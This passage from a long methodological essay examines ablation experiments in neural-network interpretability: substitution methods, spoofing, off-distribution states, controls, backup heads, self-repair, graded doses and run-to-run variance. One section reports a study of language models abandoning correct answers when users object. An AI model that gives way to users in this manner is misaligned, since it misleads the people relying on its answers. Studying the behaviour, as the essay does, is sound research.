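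Batch normalisation presents a similar difficulty. Dividing by σ helps standardise the layer's outputs and also rescales the gradients in the smoothness bound, so switching off the division removes both effects.

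## Telling specific effects from general damage

Disabling part of a trained network avoids the side effects of retraining, but a drop in performance is ambiguous. It may mean that the part performed the function being studied, or only that removing it harmed the network as a whole.

The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the difficulty with a radio. If removing a part makes the radio howl, it does not follow that the part was a howl suppressor. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gregory explained that removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works in a new internal environment. He thought many neurologists made the mistake of concluding that a brain region had been preventing a symptom because the symptom appeared after the region was lost.

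In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested ablation on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time in simulation and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not for others. A researcher who did not know the design might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in an addition, that are not specific to any game.

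General damage can also make the four-arm table from the running example misleading. Suppose the classifier chooses among ten labels, and the ablation harms the network so badly that it guesses at random. Accuracy is then 10% with or without the new method, so the controlled direct effect is zero and the eliminated effect is the full five points. Any sufficiently destructive intervention would produce the same result, even one unrelated to feature diversity.

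### What to put in place of the missing part

Later layers need a value from every component, so researchers who ablate one have to supply a substitute. The common methods differ in what they supply:

- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
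- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm, which researchers find by gradient descent.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways a substitute can do harm. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. Spoofing may cause the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or put the network in a state that never arose in training because the substitute conflicts with the other components' outputs. Researchers who want to know what a component contributes are interested only in the effect of deletion.

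To see how specific effects differ from general damage, suppose a component outputs 9 for singular nouns and 11 for plural nouns, which are equally common. The next layer subtracts 10, so the result is −1 or +1. The table shows the average squared change in this result under four methods.

| Method | Value supplied | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 at random | 2 |
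| Optimal | 10 | 1 |

Fixing the value at 10 leaves the network with no information about whether the noun is singular or plural, and does 1 unit of harm. Zero ablation does another 100 units of harm because it also removes a constant that carried no information. Resampling does twice as much harm as mean ablation because half the time it supplies the value for the wrong kind of noun, which is worse than supplying no information.

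Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result for a simplified network in which the components' contributions add together. Patching changes the result in proportion to the difference between a component's levels on two inputs, while zero ablation changes it in proportion to the component's absolute level. In the example, patching shifts the result by 2, and zero ablation shifts it by 9 or 11, depending on the input. A component with the same large output on every input would look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under patching.

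Zero ablation is especially risky in language models because all components add to the same running total. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can push relevant later components into unfamiliar states. In the paper's experiments, a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more parts to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

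Mean ablation can give a component a value that no real input produces. For example, if a component always outputs either 0 or 10, its average might be 5. Resampling uses a real value, but that value comes from a different input and can conflict with the rest of the network's activity. Counterfactual ablation reduces this conflict, but researchers have to construct a suitable matched input for each task, and the substituted value may still carry some useful information about the original input.

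Li and Janson prove that no substitute chosen independently of the input can do less harm on average than the optimal constant. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, and the average harm over many constants can't be lower than the harm from the best one. Any harm beyond that minimum is therefore spoofing. They measured this excess for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task described earlier. For the median component, the loss increase from optimal ablation was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation, so most of the apparent importance under those three methods was spoofing.

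The ablation method also affects which components look important. Component rankings under zero ablation correlated at 0.590 with those under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation. In a claim about mediation, each constant is a different reference level, so eliminated effects from different methods are not directly comparable.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every available constant may convey some information to later layers. The constant that does the least harm may also be a value that the component never produces on a real input.

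### Internal states that never occur naturally

Replacing part of a network's state with values from another real input can still produce a state that no real input would. Suppose the network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such states unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention on language models produced states outside the natural distribution.

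For many claims, such a state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning units that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the answer under the intervention. The network may then give the answer the researchers expected, but for a reason that never applies in normal use.

Their worked example is a network with internal states of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and three units. Each unit computes a sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

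- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network adds the three outputs and answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. To test what distinguishes the classes, researchers subtract the average B state from the average A state and add the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
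|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted states produce the expected answer, A, but one does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. The last row, which follows from the same formulas, shows a risk of mean ablation. The average of two natural A states has a total of zero, so the network classifies it as B.

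The distance between an altered state and natural ones does not always reveal this problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. If anything, states that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural ones.

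Liu and Chen did better by examining later layers. They restricted units there to the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

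In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions the model mainly uses from their search. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, although this check would miss pathways whose units all stay within their normal ranges.

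### Removing the right part and measuring the right thing

An ablation can also damage a network without removing the intended part. Huang, whose test of GPT-2 small on repeated words was described earlier, found this error in existing code. In each layer of the model, twelve attention heads compute separate outputs, which a matrix then mixes. If two heads output a and b, the mixed outputs might be a + b and a − b. To disable the first head, researchers have to set a to zero before the mixing. The faulty code zeroed part of the result afterward, which in this example would remove a + b instead of just a.

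The code ran without errors and produced a plausible effect for every head. But across all 144 heads, these effects correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

Accuracy can also hide the damage an ablation does. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. Its accuracy on arithmetic couldn't fall any further, and on copying, an ablation could make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's first choice. Huang therefore measured the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, in nats.

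The floor is particularly misleading when researchers use the comparison task to test whether an effect is specific. If they measured only accuracy, an ablation that damaged everything could lower the copying score while leaving arithmetic at 0%, and so appear to affect only copying.

### Controls in order of strength

Researchers can compare an ablation with several controls, each of which excludes an explanation that the weaker ones leave open.

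| Control | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random part | Removing any part does this much harm | The part is in a sensitive layer or has a large output |
| Part matched by layer and size | Position or size accounts for the harm | The part supports many different tasks |
| Unrelated task | The harm is equal on all tasks | The target task is more fragile |
| Double dissociation | One task is more fragile than the other | The part does something more basic than the task |

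In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) zeroed eight image-classifier filters that responded selectively to one class, and accuracy on that class fell by 38.3 percentage points on average. As a control, they zeroed eight random filters, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The selected filters clearly matter more than most. But they are probably also more active on images of their class, so zeroing them changes the network more. Because the random filters were matched only in number, the comparison does not rule out that this larger change caused the larger drop in accuracy.

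Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected five. Ablating the selected heads had an effect of 0.412 nats, which is the fall of about a third in the probability of the correct word reported earlier. The average effect was 0.029 nats for the random sets and 0.051 for the sets from the same layers, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. Matching by layer mattered because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, and everything later in the network depends on those layers. But Huang didn't match the size of the heads' outputs and used only zero ablation, so spoofing may account for part of the difference.

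The effect was also highly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the examples. That is good evidence against a chance result, but general damage would be repeatable too.

To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the increase in loss on arithmetic from the increase on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so disabling the heads raised the loss on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as on copying. Random sets of heads averaged a difference of only 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that about 8% of them produced a difference at least as large as the selected heads did (p = 0.078). Huang then ran one larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274.

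Huang concludes that these heads have a real effect on copying but that the evidence does not establish that the effect is specific to that task. The heads' positions also make a specialised role less likely. Induction heads rely on an earlier layer, so the three selected heads in the first layer can't be induction heads, although they might supply information to them.

DistilGPT2 did pass the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats against 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). But arithmetic was a poor comparison task for both models, since neither could do it. GPT-2 small typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.06%, so ablation had little arithmetic ability to damage. A fairer comparison would use a task the model does about as well as copying.

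Even when the unrelated task used for comparison is suitable, the target task may be more fragile. Mild general damage might lower performance on a hard task and leave an easy one intact. A double dissociation addresses this problem by showing that removing part A harms task 1 but not task 2, while removing part B harms task 2 but not task 1. If task 1 were simply more fragile, general damage from removing part B should have harmed it too.

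The microprocessor shows the limits of this control. Disabling some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, and disabling others stopped only Space Invaders, so a researcher could find a double dissociation between the two games. This would correctly show that the games need different transistors at start-up, but no transistor is devoted to either game. An ablation can only reveal functions that the chosen tasks separate. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor ran a program that repeated a single mathematical operation.

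### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Two parts of a model can also be hard to tell apart because they share properties. Through few-shot learning, a language model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. Some researchers have attributed this ability to induction heads, the copying heads described earlier, and others to function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. Adding that summary to the model's internal state can make it perform the task without useful examples.

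In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on where it attends in repeated random text. They also gave every head a function-vector score, based on how well its average output on a task restores the correct answer when the examples in the prompt have shuffled labels.

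In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads did similarly well on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt first used mean ablation to remove the top induction heads and, separately, the top function-vector heads. Both removals reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads reduced it most. This comparison could not isolate the effect of induction heads, because the top induction heads were much more likely than random heads to work partly as function-vector heads. They therefore repeated each removal while leaving the top 2% of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters,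 removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison slightly favours function-vector heads because of how the heads were selected. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only its attention pattern. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to choose and test the heads, which avoids counting the same result twice but does not make the two scores equivalent. Even so, this bias can't easily explain why induction heads mattered no more than random ones once the strongest function-vector heads were protected from ablation.

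Earlier researchers reached a different conclusion partly because they measured learning from context differently, as the drop in the model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The two results form an imperfect double dissociation, because the difference on the loss measure shrank as models grew, and the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

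General damage can also increase the loss measure, which is the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 between those points, an improvement of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.5 and 2.9, the improvement grows to 0.6 even though the model has become worse at both points. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which introduced the measure, reports that removing most other heads appeared to increase it. The paper suggests this happened because worse ordinary prediction leaves more for learning from context to improve. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decrease it reports after removing induction heads.

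All of these ablations used fully trained models, so they don't show that induction heads are unimportant for learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. Researchers could test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

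### A direction for giving way to users

Researchers can also ablate a direction, meaning a particular combination of internal values. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction associated with giving way to users. They asked language models factual questions and then objected to the answers, which often led the models to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For each model, they averaged the difference between its internal states when it gave way and when it held firm on the same question. They accepted this direction only if it scored at least 0.70 at distinguishing the two outcomes on questions not used to compute it (chance is 0.5).

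The direction in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778. Removing it at every layer reduced the model's reversals of correct answers from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3).

As a negative control, Aamir and Bin Adil removed a direction that had failed their test, with a score of 0.632. If this had also changed the model's behaviour, the procedure might have been causing general disruption. Reversals fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. They count this as no effect and conclude that the result in Qwen2.5-7B reflects a specific mechanism.

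The control is too weak for that conclusion. Its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the rejected direction could have had as large an effect as the accepted one. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives the accepted direction an effect 2.7 points larger, with a 95% range from about 8 points larger to about 3 points smaller. The rejected direction also came from a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be easier or harder to disrupt.

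A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a direction that barely passed, at 0.710. Removing it changed reversals by between −2.0 and +4.8 points, which excludes a fall of 4.8 points. The procedure therefore does not reduce reversals in every model. But Llama is from another model family, and about 13% of its responses degenerated into repetition both with and without the ablation, so it is not a matched control either.

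A better control would remove random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself, matched for how much the model's internal states vary along them. The researchers could also measure how often the model corrects wrong answers when users object after the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil measured such corrections in the unmodified models. The comparison would show whether the model had become better at defending correct answers or just less responsive to users, because a less responsive model would reverse fewer correct answers but also correct fewer wrong ones.

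## When removing a component changes nothing

General damage can make an irrelevant component look important. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component plays no part because removing it made no difference. Suppose that in the running example the new method still scores 75 when the penalty suppresses feature diversity. Even if enough training runs confirm that the score is practically unchanged, diversity may still be involved in the method's benefit. This can happen in four ways:

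- The penalty barely changed diversity.
- Another component does the same work, and either one is enough.
- Other components respond to the removal and offset the loss.
- Diversity helps by one path and harms by another, and the two effects cancel.

### Weak manipulation

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen showed that when experimenters control the mediator only partly, the measured eliminated effect includes only the mediation and interaction that the manipulation itself produces. In their survey, for instance, some respondents may not believe what they are told about a nominee's party. If nobody's belief changes, the mediation and interaction produced by the manipulation are both zero, so the result is null however important the belief is.

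Partial control therefore generally shrinks the eliminated effect. The researchers call such estimates conservative, which is right if the claim is that the mediator matters, since full control would usually have produced a larger effect. The bias favours the opposite claim, that the mediator does not matter, so the estimates are not conservative as evidence for it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring M after every intervention. If the penalty was meant to leave 5 independent features but the network finishes training with 57 instead of 60, unchanged accuracy is almost no evidence about the effect of diversity. Researchers need to measure M in every arm rather than infer it from the penalty's strength, because a penalty that reduces diversity in the baseline may fail to do so when combined with a method that increases it.

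### Redundancy

Suppose the new method changes two properties of the network, A and B, and either one is enough to raise accuracy from 70 to 75.

| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 75 | 75 |
| A removed | 75 | 70 |

Removing A or B alone doesn't lower the score, but removing both lowers it by all five points. A researcher who tested the properties one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

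Adding a property can show an effect that removing it does not. The baseline has neither A nor B, and adding A alone raises its accuracy from 70 to 75. In the terms used earlier, the natural indirect effect through A is 0, but the pure indirect effect is 5.

Joint removal also distinguishes substitutes from links in a chain. If A worked only by producing B, removing either or both would lower performance by five points, so the joint loss would be less than the sum of the separate losses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in all 36 pairs they tested between two successive stages of GPT-2's circuit for the name task. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports it in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. The effect of removing related features together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects for pairs and 0.59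 times for threes. The paper calls this redundancy, but a chain could produce the same ratios. In the kind of redundancy shown in the table, joint removal lowers performance by more than the sum of the separate losses.

The table shows what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two causes operate at once and each is sufficient for the effect. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a backup acts only if the first fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that preemption may be easier to discover, since researchers can remove a known component and look for others that start to matter. With overdetermination, removing either component alone changes nothing, so researchers may have to search through sets of components. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

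### The backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across backups while tracing how GPT-2 small performs the name task. They had identified three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and called them name movers. To check that they had not missed any similar heads, they removed all three at once. The score difference between the correct and incorrect names fell by only 5%.

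Other heads had begun to influence the output directly. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of them behaved much like the original three, while the other four attended to the wrong name at least as much as to the right one.

Removing heads one at a time would probably have missed the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of removing each from the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking the heads by how much each one's importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

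However, the label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effect of removing each head before and after ablating the name movers. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, the effect was about the same, so they were not compensating for the missing name movers. The effect of another backup head, L10H2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. L10H7, which normally favours the wrong name and is not a backup head, changed even more, from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the apparent rescue may therefore come from heads that stop harming the task.

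Removing more components can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit's 26 heads, the score difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone lowered the score difference more in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The discrepancy comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit, which help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Ablating these heads lowers the score difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. Their importance therefore depends on which other components are intact, and ablating them together measures it only for the components that remain.

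Researchers can also search for backups after removing a whole circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that process whether something is animate. In all four models tested, a second search found almost nothing that could replace the original circuit. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

Even the 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, is incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They could not try all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no serious mismatch, but a search designed to find one found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference.

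### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, so that the network would benefit from spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Ordinary training may be enough, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for data with a hierarchical structure, gradient descent spreads predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate for the loss of one.

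McGrath and colleagues gave their model 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. The researchers called this the Hydra effect and warned against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

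Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and in single heads. They defined it as

Self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found it in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

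Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Before predicting a word, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. A head whose output points in the same direction as the running total makes the total larger, so removing the head shrinks the divisor and magnifies everything else. Suppose the correct word scores 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing it magnifies what remains by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. They suggest freezing the divisor during an ablation, which removes this source of self-repair.

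They also found that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in other text, even without ablation. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one normally copies the name and cancels the signal.

### Paths that cancel

An unchanged output can also mean that a component made no net difference. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is the sum of an early component and a later one that responds to it.

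| | Early component intact | Early component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Later component is a backup | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Later component cancels the early one | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Removing the early component leaves the output unchanged in both rows. In the first row, that component normally produces the whole output, while in the second, its two paths to the output cancel. If researchers hold the later component at its original value during the removal, the output falls by 4 in both rows, revealing the early component's hidden direct contribution. They can then distinguish the two cases by the later component's value in the intact network, which is 0 in the first row and −4 in the second.

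Cancellation is often partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds x to the score of a word and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x. This looks like 70% self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

The same can happen with a property that develops during training. More diverse features might add three points by capturing more of each image and subtract three by making the training set easier to memorise. Holding diversity down would then change nothing. That null result is correct about the net effect, but ignoring diversity would be a mistake, because a developer who reduced memorisation in some other way could gain the three points. Repeating the ablation with much more training data, which makes memorisation harder, might reveal this gain.

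### Graded doses

A single deletion provides two measurements of a later component, one before and one after. These cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that was already opposing it and now opposes it less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) separated the two possibilities by weakening a component's signal in steps.

They asked four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values along a line through the ones they take on the two statements:

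Value at dose λ = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two natural values, and Δ is the partner statement's value minus the current statement's value. Suppose a neuron takes the value 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m = 5, and Δ = −6 for the true statement.

| Dose λ | Value on the true statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8 | Unchanged |
| 0 | 5 | No information about which statement it is |
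| −1 | 2 | Same as on the false statement |
| −1.67 | 0 | Zero ablation |

An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter does not choose it. In this example, zero ablation goes beyond removing the information and makes the neuron respond as if to an exaggerated false statement. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set is balanced, but individual pairs in the data received doses with magnitudes of up to 5.1. Resample ablation may do almost nothing, because a replacement value from another true statement gives a dose close to +1. The manipulation is then as weak as a penalty that leaves diversity at 57.

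At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict. They had selected these because the weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. Over doses from −1 to +1, each contribution roughly followed a straight line:

Contribution = own + γ × λ

The "own" term is what the component contributes when the core carries no information, and the slope γ is its response to the core. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The 52 with negative slopes are called counterweights because they work against the core's signal. The 16 with positive slopes are called relays because they pass it on.

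One neuron in the Gemma model shows why the distinction matters. Averaged over true and false statements, its fitted line is about −0.22 − 0.73λ. In the intact model (λ = +1), it contributes −0.95, opposing the correct verdict. Its contribution is −0.22 at λ = 0 and +0.51 at λ = −1. Removing the core's information therefore raises the contribution by 0.73, because most of the neuron's opposition to the correct verdict disappears. A researcher who tested only removal might mistake this rise for compensation.

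Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until some threshold and then switched on would have fitted poorly. But the new doses lay between the old ones, and a curve through the three original points predicted the new responses better than the straight line did. The result therefore establishes that the response is smooth but only approximately straight between −1 and +1. Beyond a dose of −1, it levels off.

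The researchers also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where others had already chosen and labelled the components. They varied two of the name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the line, all as counterweights. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope. L11H2 and L10H2 had the steepest slopes among the backup heads, and their effects also changed a lot when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers.

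From these results, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-repair is the release of opposition that exists before any ablation. The evidence is good for the components they tested, but it comes from one true-or-false task and one small circuit. They also say their results do not rule out components that have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

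*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives some reason to expect components whose removal changes nothing. As ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the suppression by opposing heads fell almost to zero, while a separate backup response grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads also reduced the suppression, but it did not produce the backup response. The reduced suppression and the backup response therefore seem to be different mechanisms, and both can contribute to the same null result.

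Graded doses are useful for training methods too. In the earlier example, a penalty that left only 5 independent features made the method's increase from 40 to 60 look essential, although 30 were enough. Training the new method at 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 5 features would show accuracy staying level down to 30 and then falling. Researchers would learn that the method needs some diversity, but that the extra diversity it creates doesn't improve accuracy.

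### Offsetting a loss and learning without the part

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, so it can only use components the network already has or arithmetic such as the rescaling described above. A network retrained without a part has thousands of updates in which to develop something the original never had. So even if a training-time ablation changes nothing, the original network may depend heavily on the part. A trained DETR similarly relies on its encoder more than retraining without it would suggest.

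A retrained network may therefore get the method's benefit through a different mediator. Suppose diversity mediates all five points of the benefit in an ordinary run. When the penalty blocks that path, the method might instead teach the network to ignore how an image is cropped, and accuracy might still reach 75. A developer could then safely stop trying to increase diversity, but the result would not show that diversity was irrelevant in the original network.

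To look for a substitute, researchers can measure other plausible mediators in both networks. If insensitivity to cropping increases only when the penalty is on, the network has probably adapted. They can also introduce the penalty late in training and track accuracy afterward. A sharp fall followed by a recovery would suggest that the network was using diversity and then learned to do without it. A sudden penalty can disrupt training for other reasons, so they would need to compare it with an equally abrupt penalty on a property that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

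## Random seeds and statistical uncertainty

All the effects defined so far are averages over training runs, but researchers see only a few runs. If the diversity penalty removes five points in one set of runs, it might remove three or seven in another. The evidence that the four arms provide about mediation therefore depends on how much results vary between runs and how many runs each arm contains.

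### What a seed changes

A training program randomly initializes the network's weights, shuffles the training data, and may also crop images or switch off units at random. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator behind these choices, so changing only the seed produces a different network from the same training procedure.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. The seeds changed the initial weights and the text in each batch, while the data source, code and settings stayed the same.

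Seeds do not always control everything researchers expect them to. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports standard deviations over three seeds, but the seed did not affect the code that shuffles the data. All three runs used the data in the same order, so the reported standard deviations probably understate the full variation.

Other seeds affect only the testing of a finished model. Language models often pick each word at random from several likely ones, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between tests, with scores varying most on sets of only 30 or 40 problems. The gains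 from several recent training methods were no larger than the variation between tests of the original model. Averaging at least ten tests removes much of this noise, but researchers still cannot tell from it how another training run would turn out.

### The training run as the unit of replication

Suppose researchers train one network with a new method and one without it, and the two score 75% and 70% on a test set of 10,000 images. If they treat each image as an independent observation, the 95% interval for the difference is 5 ± 1.2 points. With a million images, it would be 5 ± 0.1.

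These intervals describe how the same two networks would compare on more images. The researchers' claim is about the method, so they need to know how the comparison would change if they trained both networks again, which they cannot learn by testing the same networks on more images.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let σ² be the variance between runs and v the variance due to the choice of test items. With n runs of each method, each tested on its own sample of items:

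Variance of the difference = 2(σ² + v)/n

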